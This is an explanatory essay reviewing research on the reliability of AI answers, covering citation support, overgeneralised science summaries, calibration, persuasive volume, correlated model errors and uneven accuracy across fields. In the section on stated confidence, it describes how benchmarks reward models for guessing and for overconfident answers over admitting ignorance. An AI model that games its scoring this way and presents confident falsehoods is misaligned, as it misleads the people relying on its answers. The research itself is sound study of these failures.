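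An AI system can produce a false figure from correct ones, as Gemini did when Full Fact asked how many migrants reached Britain in small boats in the first half of 2026. Gemini apparently took the total up to 1 August, 14,526, and subtracted the 2,316 arrivals in July. The subtraction is correct, but the result, 12,210, still includes the people who arrived on 1 August. Both inputs were official numbers, so a reader who checked them would have found nothing wrong.

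The chatbots also gave different answers on different days. Full Fact asked them when England had last won a major football trophy. Several correctly answered 2025, the year the women's team won the European Championship, but on other days they answered 2022. Asking a question once therefore can't show whether a system answers it reliably, though a test that asks each question only once can still estimate the average error rate.

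In a separate trial, Full Fact found 39 major errors in five months, many of them about fabricated or mislabelled images. It chose claims its staff were already checking and counted only the failures, so its results don't give an error rate for ordinary questions.

Unlike most of these studies, NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) compares chatbots with what people would otherwise have used. NPR and NewsGuard wrote 30 questions based on false stories that China, Iran and Russia had spread between December 2025 and July 2026. One question was why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. The chatbots corrected the false story about three-quarters of the time. They exposed users to unchallenged falsehoods less often than ordinary search results did, while the AI summaries on search pages did so more often.

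### How often do the cited sources support the claims?

Xu and colleagues have the largest sample, having run 55,393 searches on topics trending in the United States between 13 March and 21 April 2026. Google produced an overview for 13.7% of all searches and for 64.7% of those phrased as questions. The researchers then had a language model, Grok 4.1 Fast, split the overviews into 98,020 separate claims and compare each with the text of the cited pages.

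The cited pages supported 89% of the overviews' claims. Another 7% appeared on none of the cited pages, 2.7% contradicted one of them, and the pages disagreed with each other about the remaining 1.4%. Xu and colleagues label the 7% "omitted" because the claims are missing from the sources. This figure does not include qualifications that the overviews left out, which the study did not measure.

Two people reviewed 100 of the checking model's verdicts, and their agreed labels matched 98 of them. In the other two cases, the model had judged Google too favourably. This level of agreement lessens the concern that using one language model to check another is circular.

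Petrova (2026), in *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google’s AI search summaries*, reports the result as about one unverified claim in nine. WashU (2026), the researchers' university, treats that figure as an upper limit, partly because the researchers could not collect posts from sites such as Reddit, Facebook and YouTube, which the overviews often cite. If those sites supported every unverified claim in the overviews that cited them, the rate would fall from 11% to about 5.3%. Pages about weather forecasts and school closures had often changed by the time the researchers saved them, which caused a smaller distortion. The true rate for these searches is probably between 5% and 11%.

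The share of overviews with at least one unsupported claim may matter more to a reader than the share of claims that are unsupported. Only 41.9% of the overviews were fully supported, so 58.1% contained at least one unsupported claim, which is close to Oumi's 56%. Much of the apparent conflict between the two studies comes from the unit of counting, since Xu and colleagues' 11% refers to claims and Oumi's 56% to whole answers. The similarity between 58.1% and 56% may be partly luck, because the studies used different questions and Oumi's figure covers only correct answers.

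Unsupported claims seem to cluster in certain overviews. An overview contained about 13 claims on average. If the 11% of claims that lacked support were spread at random, about 22% of overviews of that length would have none. The actual share is nearly twice as high, and short overviews account for only some of the difference. In 2.7% of overviews, fewer than half of the claims had support.

These findings may not apply to the resident's question, because just over half of the searches were about sport and she asked about five fields at once. Her answer also ends with a recommendation, and checking single claims against single pages does not test whether a recommendation follows from them. Better sources would not necessarily have helped either. Google's overviews cited more credible sites than the first page of search results did, but Xu and colleagues found almost no relationship between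 the quality of the sources and how faithfully an overview reflected them.

Longer reports give a system more chances to go wrong. At a failure rate of 5%, a report with 200 claims would contain about ten that its sources did not support. The rate may be higher. BroBible's *Study* describes an audit of AI search engines and deep research tools in which the cited sources did not support about a third of the claims.

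### What gets lost in summaries of science

Peters and Chin-Yee looked for findings that were broader in the summary than in the original. They collected 4,900 summaries from ten language models. Most of the summaries were of 200 abstracts from journals such as *Nature* and *The Lancet*, and the rest were of 100 full medical articles. They tested the older models from early 2024 and the newer ones in March 2025.

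The researchers counted three kinds of change. A summary might leave out which people or quantities a result referred to, so that a result about the patients in a trial became one about patients in general. It might change the past tense to the present, so that a result from one sample read as a general fact. Or it might turn a description into advice. One abstract reported results "supporting the use of the Mediterranean diet" in patients who already had heart disease, and a summary by Claude 3.5 Sonnet stated that the diet "should be considered" as a preferred approach.

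The models differed widely. Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 already contained a broad conclusion of one of these kinds. When Peters and Chin-Yee simply asked for a summary, the number rose to 31 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 46 with DeepSeek, 65 with ChatGPT-4o and 89 with LLaMA 3.3. Overall, after adjusting for factors such as the prompt, the odds of a broad conclusion were about twice as high in the summaries as in the abstracts. Summaries from six of the ten models differed significantly from the originals, but those from the three Claude models did not.

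When Peters and Chin-Yee told some models not to introduce any inaccuracies, the odds of a broad conclusion nearly doubled compared with the simple request. DeepSeek's broad summaries rose from 46 to 87 and ChatGPT-4o's from 65 to 80, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 31 to 24. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracy may have encouraged it, much as telling someone not to think of a pink elephant makes them think of one, but they did not test this explanation. Temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is, had a clearer effect. The odds of a broad conclusion were 76% lower at temperature 0 than at 0.7. Many chat apps do not let users change this setting.

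Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the AI summaries of the 100 full articles with summaries that experts had written for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a publication for doctors. The experts' summaries were not significantly broader than the articles, but the odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the AI summaries as in the experts'. When an outcome is common, an odds ratio makes the gap sound larger than it is. Going from 20 broad conclusions in 100 summaries to 65, for example, slightly more than triples their number but multiplies the odds by more than seven. The human writers were also specialists writing for other specialists, and a university press office might have done worse.

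This measure counts summaries that go beyond the wording of the original, and only some of those would mislead a patient or a council. In one harmless case, a summary stated that caffeinated coffee "does not significantly increase" a type of irregular heartbeat, where the original said that it "did not result in" more such heartbeats. Most readers would take the two sentences in much the same way. Peters and Chin-Yee did not judge whether the evidence justified the broader conclusions.

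### When the facts are right but the impression is wrong

The clearest measurement of shifted emphasis comes from product reviews. In *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, Alessa and colleagues (2025) found that AI summaries changed the sentiment of the original in 26.5% of cases. They also asked 70 people whether they would buy a product after reading either the original review or an AI summary of it. 84% of those who read summaries said they would, compared with 52% of those who read the originals. The sample was too small to estimate the gap precisely, and people may not buy what they say they would, but a difference of 32 percentage points is hard to dismiss.

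The 60% hallucination rate often mentioned in reports of this study comes from a test separate from the reviews. In that test, the models answered questions about news events that took place after their training data ended. The figure measures how often a model makes something up when it lacks the relevant information, not the share of summaries that contain inventions.

News answers have a similar problem with context. In the EBU and BBC study, 14% of answers fell significantly short of giving a non-expert enough background and points of view to understand the answer. When a German broadcaster asked whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, Copilot's answer implied that the salute had caused his resignation as an adviser to Trump. More recent systems may still have problems with context. Jordaan (2026), in *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure*, describes three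 audits in which chatbots could get the facts right and still lend legitimacy to conspiracy theories through poor context and judgement.

### How do AI summaries compare with human ones?

People also make mistakes when they summarise, so an error rate for AI is more useful next to one for people. *Using Large Language Models to Summarize Evidence in Biomedical Articles*, published by Colder Carras, Qureshi and colleagues in February 2026, makes this comparison. A professor of public health and a recent master's graduate each wrote short summaries of the same 15 highly cited articles. The researchers produced three more sets with ChatGPT, using versions 3.5 and 4 in August 2023 and version 5 in September 2025. Two epidemiologists rated all 75 summaries without being told who or what had written them.

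The human and ChatGPT summaries did not differ significantly in how well they captured the main points, but the human summaries had fewer errors. One assessor found no errors in 83% of the human summaries and 64% of ChatGPT's, while the stricter assessor found none in 73% and 36%. The stricter assessor also found several errors in 44% of ChatGPT's summaries, compared with 7% of the human ones. In the worst case, ChatGPT-5 summarised an article about human papillomavirus instead of the assigned one about disorders of the jaw joint.

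But the human writers left out more. ChatGPT's summaries discussed both the quality of the study and its place in the wider literature in 73% or 80% of cases, depending on the assessor, while the human ones did so in only 27% or 10%. In six of its 15 summaries, however, ChatGPT-5 warned of "selection bias" where the correct term was publication bias. A reader might still prefer a slightly mislabelled warning to none. The human writers also took an average of 14 and 21 minutes per article, while ChatGPT took seconds.

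The study is small, and the blinding did not work very well. More than 90% of the time, the stricter assessor correctly guessed whether a person or ChatGPT had written the summary, so his ratings may reflect what he expected of each. The other assessor had produced the ChatGPT-5 summaries. The published percentages combine all three versions of ChatGPT, so readers cannot tell from them whether version 5 makes fewer errors than the two older ones.

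Experts sometimes prefer AI syntheses to human ones. OpenScholar is a research system that searches 45 million scientific papers before it writes. Asai and colleagues (2024) asked experts to compare its answers to literature questions with answers written by other experts. The judges preferred OpenScholar's answer 51% of the time when it ran on a small model and 70% of the time when it ran on GPT-4o. They preferred GPT-4o's answer only 32% of the time when it ran without OpenScholar's search, and it invented most of its references. The quality of an AI literature review therefore depends heavily on the search as well as the model.

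These preferences do not show that OpenScholar made fewer mistakes than the experts, because its answers tended to cover more work and readers value coverage. The ChatGPT summaries in the biomedical comparison also contained more of what a reader might want, along with more errors. Whether the extra coverage is worth the errors depends on the purpose. Someone deciding what to read next can tolerate a few errors in a broad survey, but a doctor checking a dose needs the answer to be correct.

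### Which figures are out of date?

The companies have since replaced most of the systems in these studies. The EBU and BBC tested ChatGPT with GPT-4o and Gemini with 2.5 Flash, both from 2025 or earlier. The EBU was still quoting the 45% figure in July 2026 (Advanced Television, *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media*, 2026), but it is now best treated as historical. Full Fact's results suggest that current chatbots do better on plain factual questions, but they cannot prove it because Full Fact asked different questions. The problem behind the answers about the pope has become less common but still occurs, as DeepSeek's answer about Starmer shows.

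Two of the most alarming numbers are of little use for judging assistants that search the web. GPT-4o invented references when it could not search, and the 60% in Alessa and colleagues' study comes from questions about events that the models' training could not have covered. A current assistant would normally look such things up. It might still misreport what it found, but that is a different error, and neither number measures how often it happens.

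Peters and Chin-Yee's results are harder to dismiss as outdated. The models they tested are all old now, so their percentages no longer describe any system people are likely to use. But in their data the newer models mostly overgeneralised more than the older ones, with ChatGPT-4.5 as a partial exception. They suggest that training models to seem helpful may favour confident, widely applicable statements. If so, a model could become more accurate on factual questions while its summaries of research stayed too broad. Better scores on factual questions are not evidence that models have stopped overgeneralising.

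## Do confidence, citations and agreement show that an answer is right?

Error rates describe thousands of answers, but a reader usually wants to know whether one particular answer is wrong. The resident can look at how confidently the system answered, whether it cited sources, how well it argued and whether a second system agrees. Each of these is evidence that the answer is right only to the extent that it is more common with right answers than with wrong ones. If a system attaches links to nine in ten of its right answers and nine in ten of its wrong ones, she learns nothing from the links until she opens them.

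### Stated confidence

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains calibration by comparing a language model to a weather forecaster. When a calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, it rains on about 70% of those days. The table shows two hypothetical systems that each answered 300 questions.

| Stated confidence | Questions | Right answers, system A | Right answers, system B |
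|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 100 | 60 | 50 |
| 80% | 100 | 80 | 65 |
| 95% | 100 | 95 | 80 |

System A is calibrated and system B is overconfident at every level. B's confidence is still useful, because the answers it gives with 95% confidence are right more often than the ones it gives with 60%. A reader who knew B's record could adjust its confidence figures downward. But a system that is right 70% of the time and always reports 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, yet its confidence doesn't show which answers to doubt. Readers therefore also need discrimination, meaning that the system gives its right answers higher confidence than its wrong ones.

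Kalai and colleagues, three of whom work at OpenAI, argue that the usual way of testing models rewards overconfidence. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model asked for a stranger's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of a point if it picks a random date, and no chance if it answers "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". Developers who tune their models to do well on such tests are in effect training them to guess. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

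"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes that each test question should state a confidence threshold, t. A right answer would score one point, "I don't know" would score zero, and a wrong answer would lose t/(1 − t) points. If a model has a probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t), which is above zero only when p is greater than t. With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points. A model with a 60% chance of being right would therefore lose three points on average by answering, and one with a 95% chance would gain half a point.

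This argument shows that the tests create an incentive to guess, but not how much of the overconfidence in current systems comes from that incentive. OpenAI's data on GPT-4 fit the argument. The model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards preferred answers, and less so afterwards. But reinforcement learning also changes many other things about a model, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the tests.

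In 2026 tests, AI models differed widely in how well their stated confidence predicted whether their answers were right. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and asked for an answer and a probability each time. Some questions were impossible to answer without having been there, such as the colour of a kiosk on a Madrid street corner on a particular day. The models were ranked by Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), so lower is better. Someone who guesses at random among four options and always states 25% would score 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access. Five of the 15 models did worse than the random guesser, and the worst, Google's smaller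 Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367.

The Brier score rewards accuracy as well as calibration, since the random guesser is perfectly calibrated but scores no better than 0.1875. The most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, matched the best score to three decimal places, which weakens the paper's conclusion that it was not the best calibrated. The large gap between two Gemini models of the same generation is more informative, because it means readers cannot judge a model's calibration from the company's name.

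A good result on one kind of task may not carry over to another either. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) tested models on reading values from charts. Gemini 3.1 Pro stated an average confidence of 97.8% and got 84.3% of the answers right, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 stated 89.3% and got 97.1% right. A reader who relied on these stated confidences would have trusted the less accurate model more. The test had only 34 underlying questions, each in three variants, so the exact figures are uncertain. In a harder test, the models had to find facts in a folder that also held irrelevant documents. On questions that needed five linked look-ups, they got between 38% and 71% right, and Sánchez reports that they stated the same confidence whether they were right or wrong.

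*Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found some evidence of improvement. When models judged whether a text was faithful to its source, the verdicts of newer models such as GPT-5.2 were more consistent with their stated confidence than those of older ones. However, a model can be consistent in this way and still be wrong more often than its confidence implies.

### What readers infer from the wording

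Chat answers rarely include a percentage for how likely they are to be right, so readers have to judge the model's confidence from the wording. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how well people do this in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. For each answer from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o, the researchers extracted the model's internal probability that the answer was right, which users don't normally see. Participants read the question and the model's explanation, then estimated the chance that the answer was correct.

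For a randomly chosen pair of one right and one wrong answer, the model's internal probability was higher for the right one 75% to 78% of the time. Participants' estimates were higher for the right one only 59% to 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The internal probabilities contained useful information about which answers were likely to be wrong, but the explanations conveyed very little of it to readers.

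The participants also overestimated the models' accuracy. This may be partly because Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many questions on which the models had low internal confidence. As a result, the models got only 50% to 63% right, and the participants could not have known that the questions were so hard. The choice of questions does not explain why the participants were so poor at telling right answers from wrong ones.

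Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at spotting errors. An explanation that began "I am not sure" made them less confident, so readers do respond to expressions of doubt. All three models are now old, and newer ones may word their answers differently, but they may also struggle to put uncertainty into words. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026), GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 for calibration when it described how likely an event was, yet no model scored above 0.40 on conveying uncertainty.

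If training does reward guessing, an expression of doubt is probably better evidence than an expression of certainty, because the system produced it despite that training. This applies only to specific doubts. A line such as "AI can make mistakes" doesn't help the resident tell right answers from wrong ones, because it appears under both.

### What a citation can establish

A citation shows a reader where to look, but a working link shows only that the page exists. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes citations to sources that do not exist from citations to real sources that do not support the claim. As with the legal cases, invented sources are easier to catch.

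Suppose the resident's sentence about crime links to the study of England and Wales. The link could be genuine, but the study might report something else. If it does report the finding, the finding may still be narrower than the sentence, as it is here, because the crime figures did not include the hour of the offence. The study could also be wrong. Even if the study is sound and the summary is faithful, she cannot learn from the citation whether the system left out the research from Washington, because a citation leads only to what the system included.

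A system may write a claim from its training and then attach a real page on the same subject, as Google's newer overviews may have done. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) calls such citations "plausibility signals". Its example is ChemCrow, an AI system for chemistry, which planned correct syntheses but attributed the reaction conditions to papers that had used different catalysts or starting materials. A chemist could have used the plans, even though those papers did not support the conditions in them.

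Systems that write long research reports create more opportunities for this mistake because they divide the work among several components. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) describes one such system in its instructions for annotators. The component that writes the report can draw on a plan, which usually has no citations, on short notes from several "researcher" components, and on a register of sources, from which it may use only the titles. A claim from the plan can therefore end up next to a citation from the notes. *VeriTrace* (2026), which describes another research system, acknowledges that the system cannot fully prevent citations from drifting away from their sources.

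A citation alone is therefore weak evidence that a claim is right, especially in a system that cites something for almost every claim. Citations are useful because they make claims easier to check. In Google's AI Overviews, unsupported claims tended to cluster in certain answers, so one bad citation is a reason to doubt the others in the same answer. A citation that gives the exact passage is more useful than a link to a 60-page report because the reader is more likely to check it. Sánchez calls this kind of trace a "receipt". It shows the evidence for a claim, but the reader still has to judge whether that evidence is good enough.

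### Good arguments

Goldman argues that success in answering an opponent's objections is a sign of expertise because greater knowledge best explains it. The sign fails when something else explains the success better.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides strong evidence of another explanation. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with a person or an AI system arguing for it, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. These debaters had chosen the issues and been paid to prepare for about eight hours, but the AI systems moved opinion 4.6 points further than they did.

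The researchers then limited the AI systems to roughly the debaters' length and speed. Normally the systems replied almost instantly, with 294 words on average, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. Under the limit, the systems did no better than debaters who had been coached on how the AI argued. The limit reduced the systems' persuasiveness by 4.2 points and cut the number of checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12, but it did not make the models any less knowledgeable. A listener who took the extra persuasiveness as a sign of greater expertise would have been responding to how much the systems wrote.

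Listeners could barely detect false claims, so they could not reliably discount them when treating volume as a sign of knowledge. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. Participants' feeling that they had learned a lot was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones. Hackenburg and colleagues also report that the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims. That result is less convincing than the near-zero correlation because it covers only 13 groups of persuaders and the two counts presumably rise together.

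The experiment tests Goldman's sign only indirectly. The listeners heard only one side, so they never saw an objection go unanswered. The researchers had also instructed the AI systems to persuade, which people asking about street lights usually do not do. When the researchers surveyed participants again five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. But the mechanism does not depend on AI, because the number of claims also predicted which human persuaders did better. Together with the finding by Steyvers and colleagues on longer explanations, this suggests that the five full paragraphs before the closing recommendation are no reason for the resident to believe it more.

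### Why agreement needs independence

Goldman backs up his example of the guru's followers with Bayes' theorem, and the same calculation shows how much a second AI system's agreement is worth. Let H be the claim, X the first source's assertion of H and Y the second's. Then

odds of H after both = prior odds × P(X | H) / P(X | not H) × P(Y | X and H) / P(Y | X and not H).

The last ratio measures what the second source's agreement adds. It is the probability that the second source agrees when the first is right, divided by the probability that it agrees when the first is wrong. If the two probabilities are equal, the ratio is 1 and the agreement is no evidence that the answer is right, even if the second source is as reliable as the first.

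If a yes-or-no question has even prior odds and a system is right 90% of the time, its answer multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.1, or 9, which gives a 90% probability that the answer is right. If a second, independent system with the same accuracy gives the same answer, the odds rise by another factor of 9 to 81 to 1, and the probability rises to 98.8%.

Now suppose the second system copies the first 80% of the time and otherwise answers independently, with 90% accuracy. If the first is right, the second agrees with probability 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.98. If the first is wrong, the second agrees with probability 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.82. Agreement therefore multiplies the odds that the answer is right by 0.98/0.82, or about 1.2, which raises the probability only from 90% to about 91.5%. Copying here stands for anything that leads the two systems to make the same mistakes, such as overlapping training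 text or the same search results.

Disagreement is much more informative. If the two systems contradict each other, the probability that the first is right drops from 90% to 50%, with or without the copying. But copying makes disagreement rare. An independent second system would contradict 90% of the first one's errors, while the copying one would contradict only 18%.

The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that we may treat experts as independent until we have evidence that they are not, which would let a novice rely on how many experts agree. Goldman replies that people in the same field are very often influenced by the same third parties, so independence is a poor default assumption. It is probably a worse one for language models, which learn from much of the same text.

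### How often do different models make the same mistake?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined multiple-choice questions that two models had both answered wrongly. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, the two chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

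Faulty questions may explain some of this. If the official answer is wrong, the best models will all be marked wrong for giving the same correct one. A later study, *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (2026), finds a weaker effect, with pairs of models agreeing on a wrong answer only 10 to 12 percentage points more often than chance. But *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions that all 37 of its models got wrong, and on some of them every model chose the same wrong option out of nine.

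In law, shared errors can limit how much a majority vote helps. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models which failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%, and at least one model was right on 98.4%. But a reader may not know which model is best, and might still do better with the vote than with a model chosen at random.

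Correlations also let us estimate how many independent opinions a group of models is worth. If n sources have errors with an average correlation of r, they carry roughly as much evidence as n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.206 among ten AI judges choosing the better of two responses, which makes them worth about 3.5 independent judges, even when they are unanimous. On this formula, adding more judges of the same kind could never bring the total to five. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found a much higher correlation, 0.59, when small models made rough numerical estimates. At that level, 30 estimates from different models would be worth only about 1.65 independent ones.

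In the example of the two systems that are each right 90% of the time, when one copies the other 80% of the time, their errors have a correlation of 0.8, which is higher than either of these averages. With a correlation of 0.2, agreement between the two would raise the probability that their answer is right from 90% to nearly 97%, and with a correlation of 0.6, to about 93%. A second model's agreement therefore usually adds some evidence, but a third and fourth add less and less.

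Choosing a second model from another company does not guarantee that its errors will be more independent. Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company shared somewhat more errors, but in *A Jury, Not an Electorate* pairs of models with different origins agreed on wrong answers about as often as related pairs. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) found that the errors of a model from Google's Gemma family and a larger one from Alibaba's Qwen family were more alike than those of two Qwen models of different sizes. Asking a different model is still better than asking the same one again. In the study of numerical estimates, the errors in two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.91.

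In most of these tests, the models could not search the web and the questions had a fixed set of answers. Searching could make systems more independent if they find different evidence, or less so if they all retrieve the same page. Links within one answer can also share a source. If five links lead to news reports about the study of England and Wales, the resident has only one piece of evidence about crime.

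Goldman describes two reasons to give a second source extra weight. It may have reached the conclusion independently, as a second eyewitness or a separate experiment can. Or it may have examined the first source's reasons, looked for objections the first had not considered, and found that those objections fail. The council's road-safety officer could offer the first kind of support for the claim about road accidents by using the town's own accident records, which the chatbots have probably never had.

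## How can a reader judge a system in an unfamiliar field?

Usually the resident has no road-safety officer to ask, but she has used the same system on other subjects. Suppose she is a bookkeeper who has asked her chatbot about tax and invoices for two years and has rarely caught a mistake. That record is weak evidence that the chatbot's paragraph on burglary is accurate. A system that does well on one subject is somewhat more likely to do well on another, but recent tests have found large differences between fields.

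### How much does accuracy vary between fields?

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tested 36 models on 6,000 questions from six broad fields, including law, health and software engineering. The models could not search the web, and the researchers told them to answer only when confident. A model's score was the percentage of questions it got right minus the percentage it got wrong, so a model that declined every question would score zero. Only three models scored above zero. GPT-5 and Grok 4 got the most questions right, 39% each, but GPT-5 also got about half of the questions wrong. Claude 4.1 Opus got 36% right and still came first, with a score of 4.8, because it gave far fewer wrong answers.

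The top places in the six fields went to models from three different companies. Jackson and colleagues, who work for Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, advise choosing a model for the subject rather than for its general performance. Closely matched models can swap places by chance, so a narrow lead in one field may not reflect a real difference. The low scores don't measure how well the models answer everyday questions, because the researchers deliberately made the test questions hard for the models of late 2025.

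The differences are larger for invented references. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) found that models invented 26.6% of their references in AI and language processing, 39.4% in biomedicine, 41.8% in climate and environmental science and 50.1% in structural engineering. According to the paper, models see less structural engineering research in training because it is published mainly in subscription journals, while AI researchers put much of their work online for free. Four fields are too few to confirm this explanation, but it fits what we know about how models learn.

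A model with a good average can still be unreliable in some fields. *GhostCite* (2026) compared models' citations across branches of computer science. DeepSeek had the lowest overall rate of made-up citations, yet its rate was 2.6% in computer vision and 52.5% in another branch. In hardware architecture, DeepSeek made up 8.6% of its citations and Grok 4 made up 99.2%. A reader therefore needs to know how a particular model performs in a particular field, which she can't learn from the model's average across fields or the field's average across models.

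Broken links show the same pattern. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* reports that the share of cited links that did not work ranged from 5.4% in business to 11.4% in theology, a modest difference. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone, the share ranged from 4.0% in mathematics to 17.4% in healthcare. Gemini's rate in healthcare was only 5.3%. A broken link does not make a claim false, but a mathematician who judged Claude by its links in mathematics would have expected less than a quarter of its actual rate of broken links in healthcare.

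### The jagged frontier

The usual name for this unevenness comes from a 2023 working paper by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, published in *Organization Science* in March 2026. They described a "jagged technological frontier" between what AI can and cannot do. Two tasks that seem equally difficult to people can fall on opposite sides of it.

Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026) summarises the school's experiment with 758 management consultants, who worked without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts. On tasks about developing and marketing a new product, consultants with GPT-4 worked about 25% faster, and graders rated their work about 32% higher. The other task was a brand-strategy case in which the right answer depended on combining a spreadsheet with subtle clues in interview notes. Without AI, 84.5% of the consultants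 got it right, compared with 70.6% with GPT-4 and 60% with GPT-4 and the introduction to prompts. GPT-4 had processed the numbers correctly but missed the clues, and consultants tended to follow its analysis to the wrong conclusion.

Both kinds of task came from the consultants' own line of work, so the frontier lay within a single field, and the consultants could not reliably tell from professional experience where it was. The experiment does not measure how much ordinary work lies beyond the frontier, because it included only one such case, which the researchers had chosen to be beyond it. GPT-4 is long out of date, and a current model might well solve the case, but the tests from 2025 and 2026 found the same unevenness in newer models.

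This makes it hard to follow Lange's advice to withhold deference outside the field for which someone has validated a system, since a "field" may be too broad a unit. The resident also cannot settle the matter by asking the system what it is good at. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) found that models overestimated their ability to solve tasks. They remained overconfident after repeated failures, though some, particularly Claude models, became much less so.

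### How do people generalise from what they have seen?

Nobody can test a system on every question, so people guess from a few answers how it will do on others. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) measured how people make these guesses in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* Participants estimated the chance that an unnamed model would answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and then revised their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgments, using questions from 79 tasks.

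For most pairs of randomly chosen questions, participants did not revise their estimate. When they did, their revisions were regular enough for a small language model to predict, and they reacted more to wrong answers than to right ones. Some of their inferences would have been reasonable about a person but were wrong about the model. For example, after seeing Llama-2 70B correctly track the positions of players in a football match, participants became more confident that it would solve a second puzzle with almost the same wording, but it got the second puzzle wrong.

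Vafa and colleagues then scored eight models from 0 to 1 on how well their actual answers matched the predicted expectations. When trusting a wrong answer counted as no worse than distrusting a right one, GPT-4 scored highest, at 0.569. When wrong answers counted so heavily that a person should rely on the model only if she was 99% sure it was right, GPT-4 came last at 0.379, and a much weaker model called Alpaca came first at 0.392. The researchers conclude that larger models can induce false confidence. GPT-4's loss of its advantage at high stakes matters more than the gap of 0.013 between it and Alpaca, which is too small to show that anyone would be safer with the weaker model.

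The closest later test, though not a direct replication, is *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* by Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026). They gave 240 people a simulated assistant for three tasks in random order. It was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel planning and 90% on questions about pictures. After each of the ten items in a task, participants saw the correct answer and estimated the assistant's accuracy. When their estimate at the end of one task was 10 points higher, they started the next task with an estimate about 3 to 4 points higher.

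Biswas and colleagues treat any carry-over between tasks as irrational, since the tasks were unrelated. That seems too strict, because the same assistant did all three tasks and its abilities might have been correlated. But in this experiment the carry-over was misleading, because someone who had just watched the assistant get 90% right then used it on a task where it got 30% or 60%.

People may trust an AI system too broadly because they think of it as a kind of person. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expected an AI agent's different abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence otherwise. In *Human Learning about AI* (2024), Dreyfuss and Raux describe a related habit they call human projection, in which people assume that whatever is hard for humans is hard for AI. The researchers gave 414 school mathematics problems to ChatGPT 3.5, which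 got 82% right, compared with 67% for the average person. Its results had no correlation with how difficult people found the problems. Participants still expected it to do worse on the problems that people find hard, and they lowered their expectations more when it failed an easy problem than when it failed a hard one.

This can produce needless distrust as well as misplaced trust. In a second experiment, Dreyfuss and Raux showed parents mistaken answers from a chatbot that gives parenting advice. Some mistakes were understandable, such as explaining where to install a car seat when the user had asked which brand to buy. Others were just as useless but stranger, such as recommending a brand of baby food. Parents who saw the stranger mistakes were less likely to choose a link to the chatbot afterwards (39% against 49%), even though most of its answers were highly useful. Similarly, a miscount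 of the letters in a word is a poor reason for the resident to discard the chatbot's paragraph on sleep.

### Why are answers that combine fields harder to check?

The resident's question crosses five fields, and the same words can mean different things in each. In the breast-cancer study by Guénel and his colleagues, for example, "light at night" meant the outdoor light that satellites recorded around a woman's home. Sleep researchers would be more interested in the light that reaches a person's eyes. For someone with thick curtains, switching off a street lamp may greatly reduce the outdoor light but barely change the light that reaches their eyes. If a synthesis combines findings on the two as though they measured the same thing, its conclusion can be wrong even if each sentence matches its source.

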